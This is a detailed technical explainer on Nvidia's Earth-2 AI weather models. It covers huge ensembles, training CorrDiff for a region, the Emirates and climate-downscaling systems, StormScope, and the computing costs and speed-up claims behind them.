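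Plain random noise would be a poor way to alter the starting state, because much of it fades instead of growing into different weather. HENS uses bred vectors, which are patterns of error that the model has already amplified:

1. Take the state of the atmosphere some time before the forecast starts and add faint noise to a copy.
2. Run the model for one step from both versions.
3. Subtract one result from the other. The difference shows how the noise has developed.
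4. Shrink the difference to the original size and add it to the actual state at the new time.
5. Repeat until the starting time of the forecast.

In Nvidia's downscaling example, the initial noise affects only the 500 hPa geopotential and has an amplitude of 39.27 m²/s², or about 4 m of height. If the difference from the unperturbed forecast grows to 6 m in one step, the program multiplies it by two-thirds to bring it back to 4 m. Repeating this keeps the patterns that grow quickly, while the others fade. The method scales the two hemispheres separately because storms may be growing faster in one of them. It also adds each pattern to one ensemble member and subtracts it from another, so that the ensemble stays centred on the best estimate.

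Mahesh, Collins and colleagues ran all 7,424 ensemble members from each day of June to August 2023, producing 683,008 forecasts. Earlier tests had shown that a smaller ensemble of the same kind performed comparably to operational forecasting systems while needing far less computing. The large run's main result is a detailed sample of the tails of the forecast distribution, including weather four standard deviations from the ensemble mean. With more members, the best one at each place came closer to the observed weather, which fell outside the ensemble's range less often.

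This takes thousands of members because of simple probability. Current physics-based ensembles have at most about 100, according to NERSC's *Huge Ensembles for Extreme Weather Prediction*.

| | 50 members | 7,424 members |
|---|---|---|
| Members expected to show a 1-in-1,000 event | 0.05 | 7.4 |
| Chance that no member shows it | 95% | 0.06% |
| Typical distance of the highest member from the mean | 2.2 standard deviations | 3.8 standard deviations |
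| Chance that the real value lies outside a perfect ensemble | 3.9% | 0.03% |

The third row is based on a bell curve. With 50 members, a forecaster usually can't tell a 1-in-1,000 flood from an impossible one, but 7,424 members give several examples to count and let researchers study how the weather in them became extreme. Berkeley Lab's *Design and generation of huge ensembles of weather forecasts* describes a Kansas City heatwave for which the huge ensemble sampled the observed combination of temperature and humidity better than existing models did. Nvidia says that the insurer AXA and the risk-modelling company JBA use the method to produce hindcasts (forecasts of past weather) for insurance work.

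A huge ensemble improves the average score much less. Going from 50 members to 7,424 changes the spread term of the CRPS by only about 2%. Extra members also cannot remove an error that all members share. All 29 checkpoints have the same design and learned from ERA5, which underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones, so a count of members with extreme winds may still be too low. Checking the probabilities of rare events requires a long record of past cases, and one summer contains few of them.

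FourCastNet 3 can produce thousands of members from one checkpoint, which is simpler than managing 29. But its noise does not represent uncertainty about the starting state. Earth2Studio lets users add bred vectors too, which might help between the second and eighth days, when FourCastNet 3's members are too close together. On the first day they are already slightly too far apart, so the size of the perturbation would need tuning.

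### Forecasts beyond two weeks

The subseasonal recipe produces forecasts from about two weeks to a few months ahead. It runs either the HENS checkpoints or DLESyM, a model from the University of Washington that joins an atmosphere network to an ocean network on a grid of about 1°. The ocean matters at this range because sea temperatures change slowly and influence the weather for weeks.

Users choose the model, the kind of perturbation and the number of checkpoints in a configuration file. Nvidia's example combines 16 pairings of atmosphere and ocean checkpoints with four altered starting states to give 64 ensemble members. The recipe can divide the work among several GPUs. It can also save only part of the output, according to Nvidia's *Subseasonal-to-Seasonal (S2S) Forecasting Recipe*.

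Long-range forecasters give the chances that a week or season will be in the lowest, middle or highest third of past years, because no model can predict whether it will rain on a particular day six weeks ahead. The recipe includes ECMWF's scoring code for its AI Weather Quest, a public forecasting competition. The code uses the ranked probability skill score, which compares a forecast with one that gives every category the same chance.

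Suppose a forecast gives 20%, 30% and 50% for cool, normal and warm, and the period turns out to be warm. Adding the probabilities from the cool end gives 0.2 and 0.5 for the first two totals. Both should be 0 because the period was warm, so the error is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. A forecast of equal chances would have an error of (1/3)² + (2/3)² ≈ 0.56, so the skill score is 1 − 0.29/0.56 ≈ 0.48. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one only as good as equal chances scores 0.

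Nvidia reports that DLESyM was competitive with ECMWF's physics-based model in weeks three to five. Up to three weeks before the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, DLESyM, HENS and ECMWF's ensemble all showed some unusual warmth over North America, but none predicted both the heatwave's location and its strength well. The recipe is therefore useful for research and as a second opinion on broad risks, but a weather service should compare the recipe's scores over several years with those of its current forecasts.

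### Cyclone tracking

Earth2Studio treats a cyclone tracker as a diagnostic model. In Nvidia's *Tropical Cyclone Tracking* example, the tracker uses five fields (sea-level pressure and the two wind components at 10 m and 850 hPa), all predicted by FourCastNet 3. The tracker searches for storm centres at each step and links them to those from earlier steps, so it must receive the states in order.

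Nvidia first runs the tracker on ERA5 data from August 2009 and then couples it to a forecast model. In the ERA5 run, the number of tracks rose from 7 to 14 in 54 hours. That is too many new cyclones for such a short time, so some were probably brief false detections or pieces of a broken track. Very short tracks can distort storm counts and estimates of the chance of a landfall, so it is best to remove them first.

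The HENS recipe has included cyclone tracking since version 0.7.0, so users can keep the tracks from thousands of ensemble members without storing every global field. Earth2Studio also has a separate cyclone-tracking recipe. A GitHub review thread shows that developers were still working on its plotting and analysis code in May 2026.

### Ready-made containers

Nvidia also packages some models as NIMs (Nvidia inference microservices). Each is a container, which bundles the model with all the software it needs. An administrator downloads it with one command and starts it on the organisation's own server. Other programs then send it a starting state in a web request and receive the forecast. Nvidia released the current FourCastNet container, version 2.0.0, on 20 January 2026. It runs FourCastNet 3.

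A container suits an organisation that wants to add forecasts to an existing application without maintaining a Python environment. The application can be written in any language that can send web requests. Nvidia's manual also covers health checks, which let monitoring software detect a failed service, and installation on machines without internet access. These features matter more to an energy company's IT department than to a research group.

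The container automates less than Earth2Studio, because the user still has to fetch the starting state and supply it as an array of the right shape. The containers also don't handle connections between models. The CorrDiff container for the United States needs GEFS fields, for example, so it can't use the FourCastNet container's output directly. Earth2Studio is the better choice for changing the perturbation, adding a diagnostic model or chaining FourCastNet 3 to the Taiwan model.

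For production use, Nvidia directs customers on its download page to a 90-day trial of Nvidia AI Enterprise, its paid software and support package. Nvidia also offered a sample application for displaying and analysing forecasts, *AI Weather Analytics with Earth-2*, but by August 2026 it had deprecated the application and was telling users to move to something else.

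## How can an organisation adapt the models to its own region?

For most organisations, adapting Earth-2 to a region means training a new CorrDiff model. The organisation supplies several years of detailed weather maps and uses Nvidia's network designs and training program. Nvidia generally advises starting from random weights instead of one of its published checkpoints.

### Pairing coarse and fine maps

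CorrDiff learns from pairs of maps, one coarse and one fine, that show the same region at the same hour. ERA5 supplies coarse maps for the whole world. The fine ones normally come from the archive of a regional physics-based model. An organisation without such an archive has to run regional simulations first.

Both maps in a training pair must show the same weather. ERA5 and a regional analysis both follow observations, so a storm that crossed the region appears in each. A free-running climate simulation produces its own sequence of storms. If a developer paired it with maps based on observations, the network would find little connection between them beyond the season and time of day, and would learn to predict something close to the long-term average.

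Forecasts fall between these cases. A one-day forecast usually resembles the weather that followed, but a ten-day forecast may put a storm in the wrong country. The recipe lets developers attach a lead time to each pair, as Nvidia did for the US model, so the network can learn to rely less on forecasts made further ahead.

The inputs must also be available when the model runs. A service that refines FourCastNet 3 forecasts should choose its inputs from that model's 72 variables, which do not include rain, surface pressure or relative humidity.

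It is best to set aside whole years for testing, as Mardani and colleagues did. Weather maps from consecutive hours are so alike that a random split would put near-copies of the test maps into the training data.

### Writing the dataset class

Organisations store weather data in many formats, so they have to write the loading code themselves. In its CorrDiff guide, Nvidia tells users to write a Python class based on the recipe's `DownscalingDataset`. The class needs functions that return the coordinates, times, variable names, map size and number of samples. The most important function, `__getitem__`, returns one pair:

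```python
class CoastData(DownscalingDataset):
    def __getitem__(self, i):
        fine = read_fine(self.hours[i])
        coarse = to_fine_grid(read_coarse(self.hours[i]))
        return self.normalize_output(fine), self.normalize_input(coarse)
```

`read_fine`, `read_coarse` and `to_fine_grid` stand for the organisation's own code. The fine map has to come first in the result, although it is the network's target, not its input. CorrDiff also needs both maps on the same grid, so the code interpolates the coarse map onto the fine grid.

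Interpolating the coarse fields to the fine grid before training greatly increases the storage they need. For a region the size of the Taiwan model's, 50,000 fine maps of four variables take up about 160 GB as 32-bit numbers. The 12 coarse fields take up only 3 GB on their original grid, but about 480 GB after interpolation. Interpolating during loading saves the space but adds work for every sample, which can leave the GPUs idle.

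The class also normalises each variable with a mean and standard deviation from a statistics file. Developers should calculate these from the training years only, so that the test years don't influence training.

Rain needs extra care because most hours are dry and a few are extremely wet. In its guide *Regional High-Resolution Weather Models using Generative Diffusion*, Nvidia warns that such skewed data can make training unstable and suggests a transformation such as a logarithm. With log(1 + rain), 1 mm becomes 0.7 and 100 mm becomes 4.6, which greatly narrows the gap between light and heavy rain. But converting back magnifies errors in heavy rain, so an error of 0.1 on the log scale turns 100 mm into about 111 mm.

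A configuration file specifies where the training program can find the class, the data and the statistics, and which variables it should use. A validation section in the same file can specify other years.

### Practising with HRRR-Mini

Before using their own data, developers can practise on a small dataset called HRRR-Mini. According to Nvidia's *Modulus Datasets* (2024), it pairs ERA5 with HRRR maps from 2018 to 2021. Each sample has 64 × 64 points about 3 km apart and covers a square roughly 190 km wide.

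The input has 26 fields. Twenty are temperature, height, humidity and the two wind components at four pressure levels, and the other six describe the surface and the total water vapour. The output is the wind at 10 m, the temperature at 2 m and precipitation. The download is just under 2 GB.

Training a reduced network called CorrDiff-Mini takes around ten hours on A100 GPUs. This is enough to test the installation and learn the commands. The code that loads the HRRR-Mini dataset is a simple example to follow when writing a new dataset class. Nvidia says not to use CorrDiff-Mini's predictions for real applications.

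### Training the two networks

Nvidia recommends starting with the small network (`model_size: mini`) on the organisation's own data as well. It trains quickly, so mistakes such as swapped variables or an upside-down map show up before the organisation has spent much on computing. The developer then switches to the normal size and trains the regression network on the whole region.

The training loss should fall steadily, but it can keep falling while the network memorises its training maps, so developers also need to watch the loss on the validation years. The recipe saves checkpoints during training but does not stop automatically when the validation loss starts to rise. The developer picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

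This choice affects the whole ensemble because the diffusion model learns from the regression network's residuals. Nvidia's procedure doesn't check for overfitted residuals, but developers can do so by comparing the mean squared residual on the training and validation years. If the values are 1.0 and 1.5, the formula from Kim and colleagues gives a maximum spread-skill ratio of about √(1.0/1.5) ≈ 0.82, even with a perfect diffusion model. If the gap is much larger, adding data or ending the regression training earlier is worthwhile before training the diffusion model.

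If the region is too large to process whole, the residuals also determine the patch size. The recipe's `average_power_spectrum()` function measures how much the residual maps vary at each length scale. The `power_spectra_to_acf()` function then converts the result into the autocorrelation, which sets the minimum patch width. Larger patches take more memory and computation.

Nvidia's January 2026 guide, *How to Unlock Local Detail in Coarse Climate Projections with NVIDIA Earth-2*, adds another step to balance the variables in training. The developer calculates the standard deviation of the regression network's errors for each variable on the validation data, and enters these values as `sigma_data` in the diffusion model's loss. If the typical error, in normalised units, is 0.2 for temperature and 0.8 for radar, the squared errors for radar are 16 times as large, and radar could dominate the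 training without this adjustment. The step does not enlarge residuals that are too small because of overfitting.

The commands for the remaining work look like this, with the file paths shortened:

```bash
# train the regression network
python train.py --config-name=config_training_custom.yaml

# change the model type to diffusion in the file, then train again
python train.py --config-name=config_training_custom.yaml \
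  ++training.io.regression_checkpoint_path=regression.mdlus

# draw 32 samples per map, then score them
python generate.py --config-name=config_generate_custom.yaml \
  ++generation.num_ensembles=32 \
  ++generation.io.reg_ckpt_filename=regression.mdlus \
  ++generation.io.res_ckpt_filename=diffusion.mdlus
python score_samples.py path=samples.nc output=scores.nc
```

According to Nvidia's guide, training typically takes 1 million to 30 million samples, depending on the network and the amount of data. The guide also gives up to 200 million samples as a typical period for raising the learning rate to its full value. The 200 million figure is probably a mistake or a leftover from another project, because the rate would still be rising when training ended.

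### Scoring the result

The generation program saves the coarse inputs, the fine target maps and the predictions in one file, and the scoring program calculates the errors and ensemble scores from that file. These scores measure agreement with the regional model that supplied the fine maps. A service also needs to compare the predictions with weather station measurements, the coarse forecast and the output of regression alone.

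Whether CorrDiff does better than regression alone can depend on the score used. *Development and Evaluation of a 1.5 km CorrDiff Downscaling System* (Lee, 2026) describes a CorrDiff model trained on ERA5 and 1.5 km analyses of the Korean Peninsula. The model had a higher root-mean-square error for temperature than regression alone and matched the spatial pattern less well, but it was better at identifying the hottest 1% of temperatures.

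Lee then applied the model, without retraining it, to AIFS forecasts up to 12 days ahead. At 47 stations during a heatwave in July 2026, CorrDiff was better than the original AIFS forecast at predicting temperatures of 33 °C or more. It correctly predicted a larger share of the hot events and scored higher on a measure that also penalises false alarms. However, its root-mean-square error was higher than AIFS's.

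A weather service that looked only at the average error would have kept the coarse forecast, while one that issues heat warnings might have preferred CorrDiff. One heatwave is too little evidence to show which is better, but it is a good reason to choose the scores before training, based on what the forecasts are for.

### Starting from an existing checkpoint

In January 2026, Nvidia said that organisations could "run, fine-tune and deploy" the Earth-2 models on their own infrastructure. Fine-tuning normally means continuing to train an existing checkpoint on new data, which takes less data and computing than training from scratch. However, it may not be the right way for a weather service to adapt CorrDiff.

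In its technical guide, however, Nvidia warns that the published CorrDiff checkpoints may not work with the current training program and says users should typically only run them in Earth2Studio. For example, the instructions for running the Taiwan checkpoint in Nvidia's *Modulus Checkpoints* call for one particular old version of the code.

That page also lists the checkpoint's training data as covering 2018 to 2021, whereas Mardani and colleagues kept 2021 for testing. Anyone evaluating the checkpoint should use weather data from after 2021, in case the checkpoint was trained on 2021 data.

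Nvidia recommends starting from a checkpoint only if it is compatible, for example because it comes from the organisation's own earlier training, and meets two further conditions. One is that the new region must lie within the area the checkpoint was trained on. A compatible US model could therefore be a starting point for a service in Texas but not in Spain.

The other condition is that "at most half" of the variables in the new dataset also appear in the checkpoint's training data. This is almost certainly a mistake for "at least half". Read literally, it would allow a checkpoint that shares no variables with the new data and rule out one that shares them all. A network can reuse what it has learned about temperature or wind only if the new task includes those variables. An earlier edition of Nvidia's guide has the same wording.

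The announcement's wording makes more sense if "fine-tune" includes training new weights with Nvidia's recipe. The known users seem to have done that. The director of the Israel Meteorological Service, for instance, described its system as "our AI model trained with CorrDiff". The experimental LoRA tool that Nvidia added to PhysicsNeMo in August 2026 may eventually make it more practical to fine-tune a model that is already trained.

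### The United Arab Emirates system

The most detailed public account of a custom CorrDiff forecast comes from the United Arab Emirates, where the technology company G42 wanted local forecasts of heat, fog and rain. Nvidia described the system in March 2025. Space42, a G42 company, produced the training data, and Inception, another G42 company, trained the models.

The coarse maps came from ERA5. For the fine maps, Space42 ran WRF, a widely used physics-based regional model, for the five years from 2019 to 2023. It produced hourly maps at 2 km for the whole country and its surroundings, and at 200 m for the city of Abu Dhabi.

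Nvidia says WRF needs 960 CPU core-hours to simulate one day at 200 m. At that rate, simulating the 1,826 days in the archive would have taken about 1.75 million core-hours. A weather service that already archives its regional model's output avoids this computation.

The WRF simulations took their large-scale weather from the American GFS system, while CorrDiff's inputs came from ERA5. The two usually agree closely, but where they differ, CorrDiff has to learn the difference as well as the local detail. Developers who run new simulations for training could avoid this by driving them with the same data they use as CorrDiff's input.

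To make a forecast, the system works through these steps:

1. Download the current state of the atmosphere from GFS.
2. Run FourCastNet 2, which produces a global state every six hours.
3. Use another AI model to estimate the hours in between.
4. Run the first CorrDiff model, which refines each hour from 25 km to 2 km for the whole country.
5. Run the second CorrDiff model, which refines the area around Abu Dhabi from 2 km to 200 m.
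6. Calculate a fog index from the results.

On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, G42 found it best to use one for the global forecast and interpolation, and the other seven for CorrDiff. CorrDiff downscales each hour independently, so the seven GPUs can work in parallel.

The fog index is a rule-based estimate of how likely and how thick fog will be. It is a practical way to forecast fog, which the training maps do not contain directly, but its accuracy depends on the rule as well as the predicted weather. G42 also added its own treatment of precipitation to improve the rain maps, but Nvidia does not explain how it works.

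Chaining two CorrDiff models lets each one handle a manageable increase in resolution. But the second model refines the first model's output, so if the first puts the sea breeze in the wrong place, the second will add street-scale detail to that error. An organisation that copies this design should test the whole chain as well as each model with ideal inputs.

Nvidia reports that the system produces one day of forecasts at both resolutions in 170 GPU-seconds, but gives less evidence of their accuracy. A sample wind map shows the buildings of Abu Dhabi slowing the afternoon sea breeze, and temperature maps show more detail at each resolution. These examples suggest that CorrDiff learned typical local patterns, but they do not show how often its forecasts are right.

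The hardest test was the storm of April 2024, which brought more than 250 mm of rain in less than 24 hours, the country's heaviest rainfall in 75 years. The models' training data ended before the storm. A later version of the 2 km model, tuned for rain, reproduced the structure of the rainfall better than the earlier one, and Nvidia says the amounts broadly matched observations.

The match is encouraging, because the training data probably contained nothing similar. But G42 was still analysing the rainfall statistics when Nvidia published its account, which includes no table of scores. If the developers tuned the new version with this storm in mind, little can be inferred from the match about how well it will predict the next one. The example is good evidence that an outside company can build a complete local system with Nvidia's recipe, but weak evidence that the system beats WRF or a simpler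 correction.

### Adding detail to climate projections

Nvidia's guide from January 2026 instead uses CorrDiff to turn coarse climate projections into detailed daily weather. The input comes from CanESM5, a Canadian climate model with grid points about 2.8°, or 300 km, apart. The target is ERA5 at 0.25°, although ERA5 was the coarse input in Taiwan and the Emirates.

An ordinary CanESM5 run would not match the actual weather on any given date, so Nvidia trained CorrDiff on CanESM5 runs in which climate scientists kept the large-scale winds and pressure close to an earlier reanalysis. Once trained, CorrDiff no longer needs a matching target, so it can process free-running projections of the future.

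CanESM5 provides daily data, but ERA5 is hourly. To predict a given hour, CorrDiff receives the CanESM5 data for that day, the day before and the day after, along with the hour. It can then give more weight to the previous day just after midnight and to the following day late in the evening.

The 74 climate variables for each of three days make 222 input fields. Nvidia adds the hour, the sun's position and seven fixed fields, such as terrain height and distance from the ocean, bringing the total to 231. Sea surface temperature has no values over land, so the developers filled the gaps smoothly from nearby water to avoid an artificial jump at the coast.

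They tested the model on 2010 and compared its daily averages with simple interpolation:

| | Interpolated CanESM5 | CorrDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 m, mean absolute error (K) | 2.06 | 0.99 |
| Temperature at 2 m, average bias (K) | 0.97 | −0.11 |
| Eastward wind at 10 m, mean absolute error (m/s) | 1.55 | 0.87 |
| Northward wind at 10 m, mean absolute error (m/s) | 1.55 | 0.87 |
| Northward wind at 10 m, average bias (m/s) | −0.01 | 0.20 |

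CorrDiff halved the temperature error and cut the wind errors by 44%, though it introduced a small bias in the northward wind. Removing CanESM5's overall warm bias explains only a small part of the temperature improvement. Subtracting 0.97 K everywhere would lower the root-mean-square error from 3.19 K to about 3.04 K, whereas CorrDiff lowered it to 1.55 K.

Interpolation is a weak baseline, however. A standard correction for each location and season would probably remove much of its error over mountains and coasts, and Nvidia does not compare CorrDiff with such a correction. Nvidia also gives no scores for the regression network alone, so the test does not show how much the diffusion step contributes.

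Nvidia also reports that an eight-member ensemble's CRPS was lower than its mean absolute error, and takes this as a sign that the spread reflects real uncertainty. But as in the Taiwan test, almost any sensible spread would lower the CRPS. Risk analysts estimating rare losses should ask for the spread-skill ratio and counts of extreme events.

The larger uncertainty is whether a correction learned from past weather will still be right in a much warmer climate, because there are no observations to test it against. When Nvidia applied the model to a high-emissions projection up to 2100, its temperature correction stayed stable, but its corrections generally varied more in later decades, especially for wind.

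One sample map for September 2037 contains a hurricane and a typhoon that the coarse data do not visibly show. These are plausible storms, not predictions for that date. S&P Global Energy is developing the method to estimate damage to buildings, power systems and transport across many possible futures. For that use, the storms' frequency and strength matter more than the realism of any one map.

### Testing the rules of thumb

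Nvidia recommends using at least 50,000 training samples and increasing resolution by no more than 16-fold, or 11-fold if the output includes new variables. Several working models do not meet these guidelines.

| Model | Training samples | Times finer than the input |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2 km | 24,154 | 12.5 |
| Emirates, 2 km | Up to 43,824 | 12.5 |
| Abu Dhabi, 200 m | Up to 43,824 | 10 |
| Korean Peninsula, 1.5 km | – | About 17 |
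| CanESM5 to ERA5 | About 138,700 | About 11 |

The Taiwan model was trained on less than half the recommended 50,000 samples. It still produced realistic rain and improved on interpolation, so the recommendation is not a strict minimum. But its ensemble was far too narrow, and lack of data is one likely cause. A service that mainly wants detailed maps can probably manage with fewer samples than one that wants reliable probabilities.

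The number of samples is also a poor measure of how much weather the training data covers. If each sample is a full hourly map, 50,000 samples cover 5.7 years. But Nvidia allows each patch to count as a sample, and the US map fits eight non-overlapping patches, so 6,250 hours would be enough to reach 50,000 samples. That is about 260 days, which would leave out a whole season.

The climate example has a similar problem. Its 138,700 samples are 38 years of daily data from ten CanESM5 runs. All ten runs follow the same observed weather, so the targets cover only 13,870 different days, a tenth of the sample count. That is still far more variety than in the Taiwan data.

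Developers should therefore count the years, seasons and examples of the events that matter to them in their archive. For a service that needs typhoon forecasts, the number of typhoons is more useful to know than the number of maps, as the Taiwan model's trouble with typhoons shows.

The limits on resolution are also approximate. The Korean model slightly exceeds even the 16-fold limit, and both it and the Taiwan model produced useful detail in some respects. Nvidia does not publish the experiments behind the two limits, so they are best treated as a warning to test more carefully. An organisation that needs a larger increase could combine two models, as the Emirates system does to make its maps 125 times finer.

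### Adapting StormCast and StormScope

The newer regional recipe can train several kinds of model with the same program. The developer chooses the kind by listing what the network receives:

| Model type | What the network receives | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| StormCast | The current detailed state and the coarse weather | The next detailed state |
| StormScope | Recent detailed images | The next image |
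| CorrDiff | The coarse weather | The detailed weather at the same time |

StormCast needs a different kind of training archive than CorrDiff does. Each training example contains two consecutive detailed states as well as the coarse weather, so the archive must have few gaps. The published version uses 99 detailed variables, many of them at heights that a forecasting centre may not archive. An organisation running StormCast also needs a new detailed analysis every time it starts a forecast.

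To connect these data, the developer writes a class much like the one for CorrDiff. Nvidia includes a version that supplies made-up data to help find out why training is slow. If the program runs much faster with it, the problem is in loading the real data, not in the network. Nvidia's simple forecast program supports only the original American set-up, so users with their own data should run the finished model in Earth2Studio.

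StormScope needs frequent satellite images instead of a regional weather model, so it could appeal to countries without one. In January 2026, Nvidia said that developers could train it for other regions with similar satellite coverage. Six months later, Nvidia itself trained it for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Nvidia's *PhysicsNeMo Checkpoints* (2026) describes StormScope-Meteosat, a model released on 27 July. It uses images from Europe's newest weather satellites, which arrive every ten minutes with a resolution of 2 km directly below the satellite. One version covers Europe, and the other covers a much larger area that includes the Middle East and Africa, with about seven times as many points.

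The training data cover only 19 months, from November 2024 to May 2026, but take up 25 TB even after compression. A short satellite record therefore doesn't prevent training, but handling that much data may be difficult. The training period includes just one full European summer, and the test data come from a single month, October 2024, so they can't show how well the model predicts summer thunderstorms.

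StormScope-Meteosat predicts 16 satellite channels and no radar. It can show how clouds will move and grow, but a user who needs rainfall amounts has to estimate them from the images or train a version with radar data. Nvidia describes a version for hailstorms that was developed with Colorado State University and trained on radar data from Colorado and Wyoming.

A short-range forecast loses value quickly, so a service must also receive and process the images fast. If the images arrived half an hour late, a quarter of a two-hour forecast would already be in the past. *Building a Low-Latency Earth-2 Nowcasting Pipeline with Earthmover* (2026), by staff of Nvidia and the data company Earthmover, describes a live demonstration that uses the European model to forecast the next two hours. Its developers found that moving data is often a major source of delay, so they download only what the model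 needs and send out results while the GPU is still working.

### Adapting FourCastNet 3

FourCastNet 3 covers the whole globe, so few regional services have a reason to retrain it. A forecasting centre with its own global analyses might want to, because the model was trained only on ERA5 and may not work well when started from those analyses. The centre would need Makani to retrain it.

The fine-tuning stage of the original training is a natural template, although it used 256 GPUs. A centre could shorten the training forecasts to save memory, but would then have to check that long runs remain stable. Nvidia also has a simpler recipe for learning how to train a global model. Its default example uses a tiny dataset and runs on a GPU with 8 GB of memory.

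A regional service can usually leave FourCastNet 3 unchanged and train CorrDiff on FourCastNet 3's forecasts. The service would run FourCastNet 3 from past weather conditions, save the forecasts for its region, and pair them with its own detailed maps for the same hours. CorrDiff could then learn to correct FourCastNet 3's recurring errors and add detail. The forecasts should be for dates after 2016, because FourCastNet 3 was trained on earlier years and may be unusually accurate for them.

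## How much computing does it take, and is a supercomputer still needed?

An organisation can run a 50-member Earth-2 forecast on one large GPU in about an hour, and can train a regional CorrDiff model on a single eight-GPU server. Training FourCastNet 3, however, took supercomputers, and weather centres still need them to produce the training data and, in almost every case, the starting state for each day's forecast.

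### A budget for one forecast

According to Bonev and colleagues, FourCastNet 3 computes a 15-day forecast in 60 seconds on one H100, so a 50-member ensemble takes 50 minutes. The members are independent, so ten GPUs would finish in five minutes.

To add local detail for Taiwan, the user runs CorrDiff once for each six-hour step of each ensemble member. With 60 steps and 50 members, that makes 3,000 maps. Mardani and colleagues report 0.18 seconds per map on an H100, so the full set would take nine minutes. Hourly maps would take 54 minutes, plus the time to interpolate the global forecast between its six-hour steps.

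The CorrDiff figure is the least certain part of this estimate. In a later report on speeding up CorrDiff, Nvidia measured 155 ms for one pass through the original diffusion network on a map of the same size. The published accuracy tests used 35 passes per map, which would take 5.4 seconds at that rate. Optimisation made the diffusion part of training about 7.3 times faster. If a single pass sped up equally, it would now take about 21 ms.

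| Program | Passes per map | Time per map | Time for 3,000 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure from Mardani and colleagues | – | 0.18 s | 9 minutes |
| Original program (estimate) | 35 | 5.4 s | 4.5 hours |
| Optimised program (estimate) | 35 | 0.74 s | 37 minutes |
| Optimised program with Earth2Studio's default sampler (estimate) | 8 | 0.17 s | 8 minutes |

Nine minutes is therefore realistic for the optimised program with a short sampler, but probably not for the settings used for the published scores. The Emirates system, which predates the optimisation, provides a rough check. It used 170 GPU-seconds to produce a day of hourly maps at two resolutions, or about 3.5 GPU-seconds per map, including the global forecast.

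The choice of global model matters even more. At the speeds that Kossaifi and colleagues measured on an A100, 50 members would take about 73 hours with the diffusion version of Atlas but just under three hours with the single-pass version.

### Storage, memory and price

One global state from FourCastNet 3 takes up about 0.3 GB at four bytes per number. The model produces one state per second, so saving every state requires a disk that can write 0.3 GB per second for 50 minutes.

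| What the user saves | Size per step | Size for 50 members and 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 global fields | 0.3 GB | 0.9 TB |
| Five global fields | 21 MB | 62 GB |
| The 12 fields around Taiwan that CorrDiff needs | 62 KB | 0.19 GB |
| CorrDiff's four detailed maps | 3.2 MB | 9.6 GB |

A service that ran four such forecasts a day and kept every field would generate about 1.3 petabytes of data a year. Most users can avoid this by saving only the fields they need, or by scoring the forecasts as they run.

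FourCastNet 3 also determines how large a GPU the user needs. It requires at least 60 GB of memory, so the smallest common choice is an 80 GB A100 or H100. Ordinary gaming cards don't have enough memory. If FourCastNet 3 and CorrDiff don't fit on the GPU together, the user can run the whole global ensemble first, save the 0.19 GB of output that CorrDiff needs, and then load CorrDiff.

HealDA needs only about 20 GB, according to Gupta and colleagues. Older global models also need less memory. NSF Unidata, which supplies American universities with weather data and software, ran the first FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather on rented machines. GPUs with less than 10 GB of memory were too small. A 20 GB GPU worked, though some models reached its limits. NSF Unidata recommends at least 100 GB of disk space and warns that loading a model can take several minutes. A service that starts a new machine for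 every forecast would face that delay each time.

GPU rental prices vary with the provider and contract length. At an assumed $3 per H100-hour, the 50-member forecast with detail for Taiwan would cost about $3, and running it four times a day would cost about $12 a day. A small service would probably spend more on storage and staff than on the GPU.

### FourCastNet 3: 60 times faster than what?

In its January announcement, Nvidia said that FourCastNet 3 rivals the best diffusion models and beats conventional ensembles while running "up to 60x faster than these approaches". The 60-fold figure applies only to the conventional ensemble. FourCastNet 3 is about eight times faster than GenCast, a diffusion model, which takes eight minutes to produce a 15-day forecast on one of Google's TPU v5 chips, with half as many time steps as FourCastNet 3.

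The baseline for the larger figure comes from ECMWF, which says that one member of its physics-based ensemble takes about an hour on 96 AMD processors, not counting the time to read and write data. The AI model takes 60 seconds, which gives the factor of 60. This understates the saving in hardware, because the AI model runs on one GPU rather than 96 processors. It also overstates the advantage of AI, because the AI model has a coarser resolution of 25 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model.

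As a rule, halving the grid spacing takes eight times as much computation, so going from 25 km to 9 km multiplies the work by roughly (25/9)³ ≈ 21. A 25 km version of ECMWF's model might therefore need about three minutes on the same 96 processors. FourCastNet 3 would still be three times as fast while using a single GPU.

Energy is a better basis for comparison than time because it accounts for the number of processors. A 64-core AMD processor of that generation is rated at about 225 W, so 96 of them use about 21.6 kWh in an hour. An H100 running at 700 W for a minute uses about 0.012 kWh. The AMD processors therefore use about 1,850 times as much energy as the H100 before correcting for grid spacing, and somewhat under 100 times as much after.

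This agrees fairly well with ECMWF's findings for its own AI ensemble, which it says uses about 1,000 times less energy than the physics-based one and produces forecasts more than ten times faster. The AI ensemble has a grid spacing of 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based one. By the same rule, the coarser grid accounts for a factor of about 41 in the energy saving, which leaves a factor of about 24 due to the method itself. ECMWF still considers the 9 km system indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system.

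FourCastNet 3 takes roughly an hour to produce a 50-member forecast on one GPU. A large weather centre can produce 50 physics-based members in about the same time by running them all at once on 4,800 processors, so switching to FourCastNet 3 would not necessarily deliver its forecasts much sooner. An organisation that could never afford 4,800 processors, however, would be able to make a forecast it otherwise couldn't.

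### CorrDiff: 22, 500 or 652 times faster?

Nvidia advertises CorrDiff as up to 500 times faster than traditional methods. The figure comes from Mardani and colleagues, who compared CorrDiff with Taiwan's regional physics-based model. That model takes about 20 minutes to compute a 13-hour forecast on 928 processor cores, or 91.38 seconds per forecast hour. CorrDiff takes 0.18 seconds, which makes it about 508 times faster.

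The August 2024 preprint also gives two other speed-ups, each with its own energy saving. The two kinds of figure should be related by

energy ratio = speed ratio × (power of the 928 cores / power of the GPU)

The cores use 15.15 W each, or about 14,060 W together. The last column below shows the GPU power that would make each pair of claims consistent.

| Place in the preprint | Times faster | Times less energy | Implied GPU power |
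|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | At least 22 | 1,300 | 240 W |
| Discussion | 652 | 1,310 | 7,000 W |
| Appendix | About 500 | About 10,000 | 700 W |

Only the appendix figures match the H100's 700 W. The others were probably left over from earlier measurements or contain a mistake. However, the factor of 22 may describe the original program better than the factor of 500, because it implies about 4.2 seconds per map, close to the 5.4 seconds estimated above for 35 unoptimised passes.

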